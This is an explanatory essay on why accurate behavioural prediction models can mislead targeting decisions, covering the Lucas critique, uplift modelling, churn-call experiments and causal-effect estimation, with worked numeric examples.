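# How targeting people changes the behaviour a model was built on

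## Predicting behaviour and intervening on it

A predictive model of behaviour is a rule for estimating what a person will do from information about them. Analysts fit the rule to records of what other people did. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, hospitals to estimate which patients will cost most to treat, schools to identify pupils who may drop out, and online shops to predict which shoppers are about to leave without buying. Most of these institutions want the estimate so that they can act on it, for example by supervising the defendant, enrolling the patient in a care programme, finding the pupil a tutor or offering the shopper a discount. An action that aims to change what someone does is an intervention, and the rule that decides who receives which intervention is a targeting rule.

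A model can predict accurately and still lead its user to choose badly, because acting on a prediction changes the conditions under which the people in the records behaved. The people with the worst predicted outcomes may gain least from the intervention. Some may resent it or learn how to trigger it. Others hear about it and change their behaviour, and the next version of the model is then trained on data that the targeting has already shaped. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, reviewed prediction systems in courts, hospitals, schools and social services and noted that some fail to improve outcomes even though their models are accurate. Economists faced a version of this problem decades before machine learning, and much of the reasoning about it comes from them.

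### What a test on held-back data checks

People usually check a predictive model by setting aside a random part of the records, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring how well it predicts the part set aside. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples. But both parts of the records come from the same people, facing the same prices, messages and staff habits. A good score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on new people from that population as long as everyone keeps treating them the same way. Liu and colleagues point out that "predict heart disease" in practice means predicting heart disease where doctors follow certain protocols for tests and medication and see a certain mix of patients.

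Past interventions are part of those conditions, and they enter the prediction without anyone noticing. Write Y for the outcome, X for what the model has to go on, and T for the intervention, with T = 1 for people who received it and T = 0 for people who did not. Then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | T = 1, X) · P(T = 1 | X) + P(Y | T = 0, X) · P(T = 0 | X).

The model learns the left-hand side. The factors P(T = 1 | X) and P(T = 0 | X) on the right describe how the intervention was handed out in the past. Suppose a clinic used to phone half of its forgetful patients, and 10% of those it phoned missed their appointments, against 30% of the rest. The model learns 20%. That figure fits neither group, and it becomes wrong as soon as the clinic phones everybody or nobody, even if the patients themselves haven't changed. Analysts often want the patient's risk, meaning the probability that the person will do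 something if nothing changes, and they can easily mistake a pooled figure like this one for it. In criminal justice, the legal scholars Koepke and Robinson use the term "zombie predictions" for scores that overestimate the risk of rearrest because the records behind them predate bail reforms or new support services.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose an online shop has 1,000 shoppers and sells a single product for 50. 900 shoppers buy it and 100 abandon their baskets. Ten of those 100 come back unprompted and pay full price, so the shop takes 910 × 50 = 45,500. A model trained on these records will correctly give a shopper who abandons a basket a 10% chance of returning.

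The shop now considers sending those shoppers a coupon worth 10. Its records contain no coupons, so the model's accuracy on those records doesn't show what a coupon would do. The shop can use the records to estimate P(Y | X), the share who buy among people it observes with characteristics X. To decide whether to send the coupon, it needs P(Y | do(T), X), the share who would buy if someone set T for everyone with those characteristics. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and distinguishes setting T from observing it.

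A model that includes T among its inputs can still fail to predict the effect of changing T. Suppose sales staff had for years sent coupons mostly to customers who seemed likely to return anyway. If the staff noticed something that X leaves out, then P(Y | T = 1, X), the probability that a customer with a coupon returns, would be high even if the coupon influenced no one.

Statisticians make this precise with potential outcomes. Each shopper has two: Y(1), what she does with a coupon, and Y(0), what she does without one. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is her treatment effect. Nobody can observe it, since she either gets the coupon or does not. But we can estimate the average treatment effect over everyone, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], or the conditional average treatment effect over people who share the characteristics X, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. If a coin toss decides who gets the coupon, the two groups are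 alike on average in everything else, including whatever the staff had noticed, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect.

Liu and colleagues set out what such an estimate requires. The treated and untreated must be comparable after accounting for X, and every kind of person must have some chance of being in either group. Randomisation ensures both. Each person's outcome must also not depend on the treatment other people receive, which randomisation does not guarantee.

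The shop runs a trial. Of every 100 shoppers who abandon their baskets, 40 buy if they receive the coupon and 10 buy if they do not, an effect of 30 percentage points. Ten of the 40 would have paid full price, so the discount is wasted on them, but the total still rises by 1,100, to 900 × 50 + 40 × 40 = 46,600. The shop then starts sending the coupon to everyone who abandons a basket.

### When shoppers learn about the coupon

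Word gets round. Of the 900 who used to buy straight away, 200 now fill a basket, leave it, and wait for the email.

| Situation | Buyers at 50 | Buyers at 40 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coupon | 910 | 0 | 45,500 |
| Coupon, as in the trial | 900 | 40 | 46,600 |
| Coupon, once shoppers expect it | 700 | 240 | 44,600 |

The shop ends up 900 worse off than if it had never sent a coupon. Each shopper who learns the trick costs it 10, so the gain of 1,100 disappears once 110 of the 900, about one in eight, have learned it.

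The trial was properly randomised, and its estimate and the arithmetic based on it were correct. But it measured the coupon's effect only on people who had already abandoned a basket, which left out the 900 who had not. The later reaction came from those 900, who changed the characteristic the targeting rule depended on (researchers call this gaming). The shop's own figures may well hide the damage. Of the 300 shoppers who now abandon baskets, 240 use the coupon, so the return rate has risen from the trial's 40% to 80%, and a manager who watches that number will think the programme is going better than ever.

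### The Lucas critique

The 900 bought reliably under a policy that gave them no reason to do otherwise. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) made the same point about whole economies. Governments at the time used large statistical models to compare policies, and these implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas thought that comparing policies this way was unsound in principle.

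A model of this kind has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x the settings of policy, ε random shocks, and θ a set of numbers that economists estimate from the past. To compare two policies, an adviser feeds in two different future paths for x, leaves F and θ alone, and reads off what happens to y.

Lucas pointed out that F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, such as how much to save or whether to buy a machine this year or next. These decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect of policy. If the government changes the rule by which it sets x, people who understand the change will revise their expectations and decide differently, so θ will change. An adviser who holds θ fixed is assuming that expectations stay the same when the rule changes. Lucas proposed writing θ as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy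 rule. The adviser then has to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule, which is much harder than estimating behaviour under one rule.

Lucas's examples are calculations rather than measurements, but they indicate how large the error can be. In one, the standard method treats an investment tax credit as permanent, whereas firms that expect it to lapse have a reason to bring purchases forward. With his figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, a credit that comes often and never lasts has about seven times the effect that the standard method implies. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, the ratio is about 4.5, though he expected more realistic delays to lower it somewhat. People's reaction to the policy strengthens its effect in this example, though in other cases it can defeat the policy.

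A seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation raises production for a while. As long as average inflation is steady, inflation and output are reliably linked in the records. But if a government permanently raises inflation to exploit this link, sellers will come to expect it and the extra output will disappear.

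Lucas conceded that the economic models forecast well and would get better. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and adjusting them in the direction of recent errors, which let the models follow slow changes in θ. This helps predict next quarter's figures, but it provides no evidence about the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, found the same pattern in neural networks trained on simulated economies, where the right answer under any policy can be computed. Networks that tracked familiar conditions closely made errors up to about 40 times as large after extreme shocks. Training the same networks on simulated data from other policy regimes cut their error under a changed rule by a factor of 10 to 280, but only in economies where the new rule led to conditions missing from the old data. The error was already small where the new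 rule kept the economy within its familiar range. Xu writes that a test on held-out data from the same regime "measures the wrong thing" for a model used to choose policy. Simulations cannot show how often real policy changes lead to conditions missing from a model's training data.

Lucas claimed little originality and credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, among others. Trygve Haavelmo (1944) stated the idea earlier, in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*. He suggested that someone testing a car on a flat, dry road would find a very accurate relation between the position of the pedal and the top speed. The relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little "autonomy", a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. A relation is more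 autonomous if it would hold under more of the conceivable ways of arranging the economy.

The obvious remedy is to look for relations that survive a change of policy, for instance in people's underlying preferences. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, judged the record of that search mixed at best and observed that economic data had yielded few stable parameters of this kind. Keynesian economists also looked for the shifts in behaviour that Lucas described and generally concluded that the combination of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s had other causes. Lucas's critique identifies an assumption that may fail, but whether it does, and by how much, has to be examined separately for each policy.

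### Interventions too modest to notice

In the model in Leeper and Zha's *Modest policy interventions* (2003), a central bank follows one of two regimes, one with low money growth and one with high. The public cannot see which, and infers it from what the bank does. Any action by the bank has a direct effect, which works through existing habits, and may have a second effect by changing what people believe about the regime. Only the second effect raises Lucas's problem. If the action looks like normal variation within the current regime, people have no reason to revise their beliefs, and the old relations remain usable. As a test, Leeper and Zha divide the projected direct effect by its normal historical variation. If the result is close to two standard deviations or more, the action is not modest.

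The persistence of the bank's shocks mattered more than their size. In one simulation with sharply different regimes, the bank raised money growth by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The public's confidence in the old regime fell from 98% to 4%, and the change in expectations cancelled almost all of the extra output. In another, the bank delivered the same total in four very large monthly shocks. Beliefs changed sharply at once but reverted when the shocks stopped, and after four years hardly any of the expectations effect on output remained. When the two regimes were more alike, even the steady monthly shocks didn't change beliefs.

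A modest action can still have important consequences. Leeper and Zha considered the US Federal Reserve's choice in October 1990. Raising interest rates for four months easily passed the test for modesty, but in their model the chance of a recession in 1991 was 53% under that policy, compared with 27% under the path the Fed actually took. Holding the rate at 8.20% for four years failed the test, with a projected effect on output of seven standard deviations.

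The reply has limits, some of them stated in the reply itself. Where people already doubt that the present regime will last, a seemingly modest action may still cause a large reaction. The test also needs a history of varying policy for comparison, which a shop that has never sent a coupon lacks. Macroeconomists still treat the defence as narrow. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, accept projections from surprise policy moves for modest interventions over short horizons, but warn that forward-looking people would eventually notice a run of surprises in the same direction. They also describe a newer approach that separately estimates how people respond to news about future policy. It can withstand Lucas's objection for a large class of linear models, provided the researcher can identify the responses to several distinct kinds of policy shock.

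A real experiment with discounts looks more like the modest case than the invented coupon story. For a month in the spring of 2016, the retail platform Alibaba offered discounts to a random set of customers who had left goods in their baskets for more than 24 hours (WashU Olin, *Olin study*, 2019). *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms* (Zhang, Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2020) analysed the experiment, which involved more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers. Sales of the discounted products doubled on the day of the offer. Over the following month, the customers who had received offers looked at more products and bought more often. They also put a larger share of the products they looked at into their baskets and paid lower prices, even with sellers who had never offered discounts. The researchers interpreted this as a possible hunt for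 further discounts.

The effects are in the direction the invented shop suggests, but they are tiny. UCLA Anderson Review's *Online Coupons Work in the Moment*, which covers an earlier version of the study with 1 million users, reports that the share of products added to baskets rose by 0.41% and prices paid fell by 0.02%. By comparison, customers were 116% more likely to buy when the coupon arrived. But customers can learn little from one month of offers, and the experiment did not test what they would do if they knew that every abandoned basket earned a discount. Alibaba was wary enough not to expand the programme aggressively.

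### From prediction to effect, and from first effect to lasting effect

There are two gaps between an accurate prediction and a lasting result. The first is between predicting behaviour, P(Y | X), and predicting how people will behave under an intervention, P(Y | do(T), X). More records of the old kind will not close this gap, but a randomised trial will, as will historical data if the analyst makes strong assumptions about how people came to receive the intervention.

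The second gap is between an intervention's first effect and its lasting effect. A trial measures the effect under a particular policy, while people hold the beliefs that go with that policy. If we call the policy π, both P(Y | do(T), X) and P(X), the mix of people who turn up with each set of characteristics, need a subscript π. In the invented shop, adopting the coupon tripled the number of abandoned baskets and changed who was abandoning them. Suppose that the 200 newcomers would pay in full if no coupon arrived. A second trial would then find that 80% of shoppers with abandoned baskets buy with a coupon and 70% without. The effect on purchases would fall from 30 points to 10, and the effect on revenue would change from a gain of 11 per abandoned basket to a loss of 3. When the deployed model is itself the policy that shifts the data, machine learning theorists call this performative prediction.

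Practitioners tend to attribute a model's loss of accuracy to drift, which differs from change caused by targeting. In ordinary drift, the data change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession, a new competitor or a change of fashion. Lucas allowed for this in a footnote, saying that shifts due to new technology probably follow a random walk. Retraining on recent records is a sensible answer to slow drift, because those records resemble the conditions in which the next model will be used. But if targeting caused the change, the recent records show behaviour under the last policy, and the next policy may change it again. A shop that retrains its model after launching the coupon will find that 80% of shoppers with abandoned baskets go on to buy, but that figure holds only while the shop keeps sending coupons.

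A shop can't control a recession, but it chooses its own coupon policy and can try to work out in advance how customers would respond to each version. It is harder to tell afterwards whether a recession or the coupons changed customers' behaviour, because both first appear as a rise in prediction errors. It helps to compare customers who were sent coupons with a randomly chosen group who weren't, since a recession affects both groups. The comparison is less useful once the second group has heard about the coupons.

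## Why the people most at risk are not always the most responsive

A phone company that wants to keep its customers will typically fit a model to records of past leavers, then call the customers with the highest predicted risk of leaving. At best, such a model estimates each customer's risk of leaving without a call, E[Y(0) | X], where Y = 1 if the customer leaves. The value of a call depends on how much it lowers that risk, which is its treatment effect, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X].

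Suppose the company has three groups of 1,000 customers, and its risk model is exactly right about all of them.

| Group | Leave if not called | Leave if called | Customers saved by calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 39% | 10 |
| B | 15% | 8% | 70 |
| C | 5% | 9% | −40 |

If the call centre has time for 1,000 calls and chooses customers by risk, it will call group A and save 10 customers. Calling group B instead would save 70. Calling everyone would save a net 40, because the calls would cause 40 people in group C to leave who would otherwise have stayed.

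Counting costs and profits widens the difference between the groups. If a call costs 2 and a customer who stays is worth 100, calling group A loses 1,000 and calling group B earns 5,000. In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta (2020) built a model to rank customers by the profit an intervention would add after its cost. In two field experiments, their campaigns earned significantly more than campaigns based on competing models.

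### Four types of customer

Marketers sort customers into four types, according to what each would do with and without the contact.

| Type | Leaves if not contacted | Leaves if contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | Yes | No |
| Certain to stay anyway ("sure thing") | No | No |
| Lost ("lost cause") | Yes | Yes |
| Driven away by contact ("sleeping dog") | No | Yes |

Let p be the share of a group who leave unless contacted (the persuadable), l the share who leave either way (the lost), and d the share who leave only if contacted (the sleeping dogs). Without contact, p + l of the group leave. With contact, l + d leave, so contact reduces the share who leave by p − d. A risk model estimates p + l, so it counts lost customers along with persuadable ones and omits the sleeping dogs, because they stay when nobody contacts them.

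We can't observe an individual customer's type or her treatment effect, and even exact rates for a whole group don't determine the share of each type. In group C, at least 4% of customers must be sleeping dogs, but the share could be as high as 9%, with persuadable customers offsetting the excess over 4%.

In Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* (2007), the consultants Nicholas Radcliffe and Rob Simpson argue that customers at high risk of leaving may be some of the hardest to persuade to stay. Many are unhappy with the service and stay mostly out of inertia, so a call prompts the decision to leave that they had been putting off. Some resent the intrusion, and others learn from the call that their contract is about to end. Even advice to switch to a cheaper plan has driven phone customers away.

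Radcliffe and Simpson describe two campaigns with randomised control groups. A European operator's campaign cut the share of customers leaving from 30% to 25%. A US operator's campaign raised it from 9% to 10%, and with a million customers contacted and 100,000 held back, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The consultants then ranked each operator's customers by expected response. The European operator could have cut departures by six percentage points instead of five by contacting only the top 80% or so, and contacting the top 45% would have matched its original result. For the US operator, contacting the top 30% would have cut departures by one point. Contacting the next 50% would have cancelled that gain, and contacting the last 20% accounted for the overall harm.

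Radcliffe's firm sells this kind of modelling and he chose the examples, so the examples are poor evidence of how often retention campaigns backfire. He and Simpson also acknowledge that a better model might show that fewer than 70% of the US customers reacted badly.

### Estimating who will respond

Marketers call a model that predicts the effect of an intervention on each person an uplift model. To fit one, a company needs records of customers it contacted and customers it did not, preferably chosen at random. Radcliffe and Simpson found that the obvious method, fitting a separate model of leaving to each group and subtracting one prediction from the other, often works badly. The effect is small compared with the leaving rates, about a fifth of them for the European operator and a tenth for the American one, so modest errors in the two models can hide the difference. The factors that best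 predict leaving may also have little to do with how people respond to a call.

In group A, the effect of a call is much harder to measure than the risk of leaving. If the company watches 1,000 customers it has not called, it can estimate their leaving rate with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 1.5 percentage points, which is easily precise enough to tell 40% from 15%. If it calls a random half of them instead, it can estimate the effect of the call with a standard error of 3.1 points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of only 1 point.

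Newer methods look directly for differences in effect. A causal tree splits people into smaller and smaller groups, choosing each split so that the estimated effects in the two resulting groups differ as much as possible. A causal forest averages the results of many such trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their sensitivity to an offer. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some members' renewal messages. In the other, a Middle Eastern phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used random forests to model each customer's sensitivity from past behaviour and personal details. The American Marketing Association reports that targeting by sensitivity lowered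 the leaving rate by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting by risk. In some instances, targeting the riskiest customers increased the number who left.

The comparison came from simulations on the data from both experiments, as Grewal notes in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*. Random assignment of the offer makes such simulations more trustworthy, because an analyst can take the customers any given rule would have picked and compare those who received the offer with those who did not. As with any trial, the result may not last once the company adopts the new rule.

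Another limitation of a single experiment is that it can link differences in response only to characteristics the company has on record. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) pooled 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company ran over 96 weeks, covering about 580,000 customers. Each week the company chose at random which eligible customers would receive an offer. Because the trials were repeated on the same population, the researchers could estimate how much more or less responsive a customer was than her recorded characteristics implied. These unrecorded differences between customers accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in treatment effects, far more than the design or timing of the campaigns.

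Ebbes and colleagues tested a targeting rule based on these estimates on data they had set aside. The rule raised revenue while contacting far fewer people. The average gain was modest, though it exceeded 10% for some campaigns, and about four-fifths of it came from the unrecorded differences. They also found that customers responded less when contacted repeatedly and recovered slowly. A company that keeps contacting its most responsive customers may therefore make them less responsive.

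### When the best targets are in the middle

Targeting by risk can fail even if the intervention harms nobody. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials at the City University of New York, where students must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. In 2017, a random half of 25,167 community college students received texts and emails urging them to renew by the June deadline. The messages raised the share who renewed by then from 37% to 43%, and the researchers found no evidence that they made any students less likely to renew.

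The researchers then asked which students the university should contact if it could reach only half of them. Choosing at random would achieve about half of the total gain. A causal forest achieved about 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 77%. The researchers' preferred rule, which combined predictions of who would file anyway with estimates of the reminder's effect, achieved around 75%. Targeting the students least likely to file, who seemed to need the reminder most, did very poorly. The best approach was to start with students who had an intermediate chance of filing and leave the least likely until last.

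A simple model explains this pattern quite well. Suppose a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by 1.3, where odds are the probability of filing divided by the probability of not filing. A student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 56.5%, a gain of 6.5 points. A student with a 5% chance gains only 1.4 points, and one with a 95% chance gains 1.1. In general, if the reminder adds a small amount δ to the logarithm of the odds, the gain is about δ · q(1 − q), where q is the chance of filing without the reminder, and is largest at q = 0.5.

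Athey and colleagues found no substantial benefit from more complicated models of the effect. They also found that students who had dropped out before the messages went out, and so had less reason to apply for next year's aid, responded less than those still enrolled. The messages helped people who were already close to acting. A more intensive intervention might work better for people further from acting, but the effect of a text message is little evidence of whether it would.

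### How past help makes people look safe

So far the invented phone company has known each group's true risk. Suppose instead that it has been calling every customer for years. Its records will show leaving rates of 39% in group A, 8% in group B and 9% in group C, so a model trained on them will rank group C above group B. If the company then calls only the 2,000 customers with the highest predicted risk, it will call groups A and C. The calls will save 10 customers and drive away 40, a net loss of 30, whereas calling groups A and B would have saved 80. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the error.

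Liu and colleagues call risk without an intervention "prognostic risk" and pooled risk "predictive risk". Phone operators often model one or the other by accident. Radcliffe and Simpson observe that an operator that tries to rescue every high-risk customer can easily end up modelling only how treated customers behave, while one that does little retention work will mostly model untreated customers. Some operators train on a mixture of both.

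*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the classic example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on US hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had sent them home because the model rated them low-risk, it would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

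The most accurate model was a neural network, which the researchers could not inspect in the same way. They decided not to use it on patients because, although they could have corrected for asthma, the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew to look for.

Collecting more records of the same sort doesn't solve this problem. If every patient with asthma received intensive care, the data contain no information about how such patients fare without it, and any estimate of E[Y(0) | X] for them is a guess based on other people. A phone company can fill the gap by randomly choosing some customers not to call (a holdout group). A hospital couldn't randomly deny intensive care to patients with asthma, so the missing knowledge has to come from doctors.

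### The defence of predictive targeting

A rule for choosing people doesn't need accurate estimates of the effect, and *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) uses this fact to defend ordinary predictive models. Suppose an offer is worthwhile if it raises a customer's probability of buying by at least one percentage point. Estimating a true effect of two points as ten still leads to the right decision, while estimating a true effect of 1.1 points as 0.9 leads the company to withhold an offer it should make. A predictive score is a biased guide to the effect, but a company can often estimate the score much more precisely than the effect itself. If the bias doesn't change how people rank, choosing by the score may work better than choosing by an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect.

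Fernández-Loría and Provost tested this on data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown advertisements to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. They trained a "causal" decision tree to estimate how much the advertisement changed each user's probability of converting, which means doing what the advertiser wants, such as making a purchase. They trained a "predictive" tree, using only users who had not seen the advertisement, to predict who would convert anyway. They then compared the two trees on a fifth of the data that they had set aside. The predictive tree did at least as well as the causal tree whatever share of users they targeted, even though the causal tree had more than six times as much training data. The characteristics that predicted conversions also predicted response to the advertisement, and conversions were much easier to predict.

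This is a strong result for advertising, but it doesn't show that targeting people at high risk works. The predictive tree picked the users most likely to do what the advertiser wanted, whereas a retention campaign based on risk picks the customers least likely to stay. In the New York trial, contacting the students most likely to file worked well, but contacting those least likely to file did not. Without trial data, a university would have had to guess which group to contact.

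Fernández-Loría and Provost make an exception for customer retention, where predictive targeting has done poorly because some effects are negative. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) also says that a score can separate strong from weak responders even when it gets the size of their responses wrong, but warns that whether an effect is positive or negative can be critical.

In *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz offer what they call a modest defence of using predictive models to guide policy. Critics such as the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán hold that a predictive model can indicate that someone must make a decision but cannot guide that decision. Grote and Buchholz reply that the causal alternatives also depend on strong assumptions, and that public health has too few randomised trials to settle most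 questions. They argue that to guide an intervention, a predictive model must stay accurate when conditions change within reason ("robustness") and provide usable information about how and when to intervene ("control").

A model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care meets both conditions fairly well. The equipment and routines on the ward are stable, and the doctor who hears the alarm supplies the causal knowledge, because they already know what treatments might help. Grote and Buchholz also discuss research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who compared doctors' testing decisions with patients' predicted risk of a heart attack and found that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Risk is a sensible guide to testing because a test for heart attacks is more likely to find something in a patient who is more likely to be having one, a reason that doesn't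 apply to retention calls.

Social programmes are harder to classify, and agencies often choose participants for them by risk. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people with worse predicted outcomes seemed to benefit somewhat more on average. In the job training trial, the estimated average benefit was about the same at every level of risk. All the estimates were uncertain, and risk left much of the variation in estimated effects unexplained.

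Choosing people by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Choosing by estimated effect was significantly better than choosing by risk only in the Tennessee class-size trial. In the other four, Sharma and Wilder found no clear difference between the two rules. They suspect the trials were too small, or recorded too little about each person, for a model to learn who benefits.

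The researchers also simulated a much better model of effects by letting it draw on people's actual outcomes, which no real agency could know in advance. Targeting with this model beat targeting by risk in every trial, and usually still did after they added considerable bias to the data. The result puts a rough ceiling on what effect-based targeting could achieve. However, much of the model's advantage arose because the ranking used some of the same information as the scoring. Wilder, in the abstract of a talk on this work, calls risk predictions "at best a noisy proxy" for treatment effects. He also proposes allocating some places at random, so that an agency can learn about effects while still favouring people at high risk.

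An agency may also want to help the worst off even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues cite research on anti-poverty programmes that contrasts "targeting on deprivation" with "targeting on impact". Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference must be to justify choosing by risk. Where choosing by effect worked at all, the agency would usually have to value a given gain at least 4.5 times as much for someone at the 75th percentile of risk as for someone at the 25th. Some people would accept that weighting. Others think people in need have a claim to help regardless of how much they would benefit, and comparing total benefits cannot refute that view.

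### When risk is a good enough proxy

Risk gives exactly the right ranking if an intervention lowers everybody's risk by the same proportion. If a treatment prevents a fifth of bad outcomes, a person whose risk is 40% gains eight percentage points and a person whose risk is 5% gains one. In symbols,

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] = r · E[Y(0) | X],

where r is the relative risk reduction. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) derives this relation for a whole trial population from the simplifying assumption that a treatment helps only people who would otherwise have had the bad outcome and does nothing to anyone else. In terms of the four types, the assumption is that there are no sleeping dogs. For the relation to hold at every level of risk, persuadable people must also make up the same fraction r of those who would leave untreated,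 whether the group's risk is high or low.

In medicine, the relative effect of a treatment is sometimes close to constant across people with different baseline risks. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026), which extends results from a lung cancer screening trial to another population, argues that relative effects are typically more stable than absolute ones when baseline risks differ, but its method still has to adjust for characteristics that change the relative effect. A biological mechanism gives some reason to expect this stability, and there is no such reason with a phone call to an annoyed customer. In the invented company, the call lowers risk by 2.5% of its original level in group A and by 47% in group B, and raises it by 80% in group C.

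If the budget is fixed and the only question is whom to choose, it is enough that people at higher risk tend to benefit more, even if the benefit isn't proportional to risk. Fernández-Loría and Provost add that ranking people by risk can then work better than ranking them by estimated effect, if risk is much easier to predict. This is likely where trials are small or effects vary little. The case for using risk weakens if the intervention can't influence many of the people ranked highest, or if contact drives some people away. It also weakens when the company has to decide how many people to contact, because a ranking by risk doesn't show where the benefit falls below the cost. The score must also measure risk without the intervention, which may not be possible if the records include many past interventions.

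A company can check most of this without building an uplift model. It can divide its customers into bands by predicted risk, call a random half of each band, and compare how many leave in each half. Fernández-Loría and Provost note that this usually takes much less data than training a model of individual effects. In the invented company, 1,000 customers per band would be too few to reliably distinguish the effect of calling group A from that of calling group B. With 10,000 per band, the standard error of each estimated effect falls to about one percentage point or less, which is enough to show that the customers at highest risk are not the best ones to call.

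## How people react to being targeted

A retention call can drive away a customer who would otherwise have stayed. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a field experiment at a South American phone company. The company used its records to identify customers who were paying too much on their current plan, and its staff phoned them to recommend a better one. These customers left at a higher rate than similar customers who were not called.

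### A recommendation that backfired

Customers on these plans bought a fixed amount of credit each month and received a bonus. Anyone who ran out could buy more, but without the bonus, so a heavy user on a small plan paid more than necessary. The company had six plans, costing from $19 to $63 a month. The researchers chose people who had spent more than $47 in each of the previous three months, had been customers for over seven months and had received no recent promotions. For all of them, at least one of the two largest plans would have been cheaper in each of those three months.

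The researchers randomly assigned 54,089 of these 64,147 customers to receive the call and kept the other 10,058 as a control group. Callers recommended the two largest plans and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months to anyone who switched within a month. Only 828 people accepted. Over the three months after the campaign, 10.0% of the treatment group left, compared with 6.4% of the control group, a difference of 3.6 percentage points (standard error 0.3). Among customers who stayed, average monthly spending fell by $4.40 in both groups. The researchers suggest that spending fell because they had selected some customers during unusually expensive months.

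Among customers who were offered a new plan, 5.9% of those who accepted left, slightly fewer than in the control group, compared with 10.1% of those who declined. A manager who compared only the customers who accepted with the control group could easily have missed the damage and thought the campaign had worked. That comparison partly reflects who accepted, because customers who were already inclined to leave had less reason to take a new plan.

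Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the call reduced customers' inertia. Many people never think about changing their phone plan, and a call that makes changing look easy may also prompt them to look at other companies. If so, even customers who declined the offer, and so received no extra credit, should have become more likely to change plans. Over the next three months, 8.2% of them switched plans, against 6.5% of the control group. People who decline an offer may differ from the average customer, but only 828 customers accepted, too few for this to matter much. Even if none of those 828 would have switched without the credit, the rate for the whole treatment group would have been 8.1%. The evidence that customers also moved to other companies is weaker, because the researchers could not see where departing customers went.

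The second explanation is that the call drew attention to past bills. In the control group, customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month left at almost the same rate as steadier customers, 6.7% against 6.1%. In the treatment group, the rates were 11.5% and 8.8%. The call also did more harm among customers whose usage had been falling. These patterns make sense if the call led people to think about how they had been using the service. The evidence about overspending is weaker. The call raised the leaving rate by 3.9 points among customers who had exceeded their plan's credit by more than $60 a month and by 3.4 points among the rest. This difference was not significant in the researchers' main model, though they report a significant difference in models that allow for a curved relationship.

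To check whether customers simply disliked hearing from the company, the researchers looked at another of the company's campaigns, which texted different customers an offer of a discounted handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among those who declined, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group. The researchers found the difference statistically insignificant and concluded that contact alone was an unlikely cause. However, contact alone may have had some effect, because the gap is nearly two standard errors, given about 9,150 people in the control group, and a text message is less intrusive than a phone call.

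### Labels that people apply to themselves

People can learn something about themselves from a company's decision to target them. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) argues that when a company chooses an advert for someone based on their online behaviour, the advert can work as a label even if its text describes nobody.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the researchers' experiments, in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant with a "sophisticated" menu. The researchers told some students that the advert reflected their browsing, told others that it reflected characteristics such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to think the advert implied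 that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. The demographic explanation did not increase interest in the voucher.

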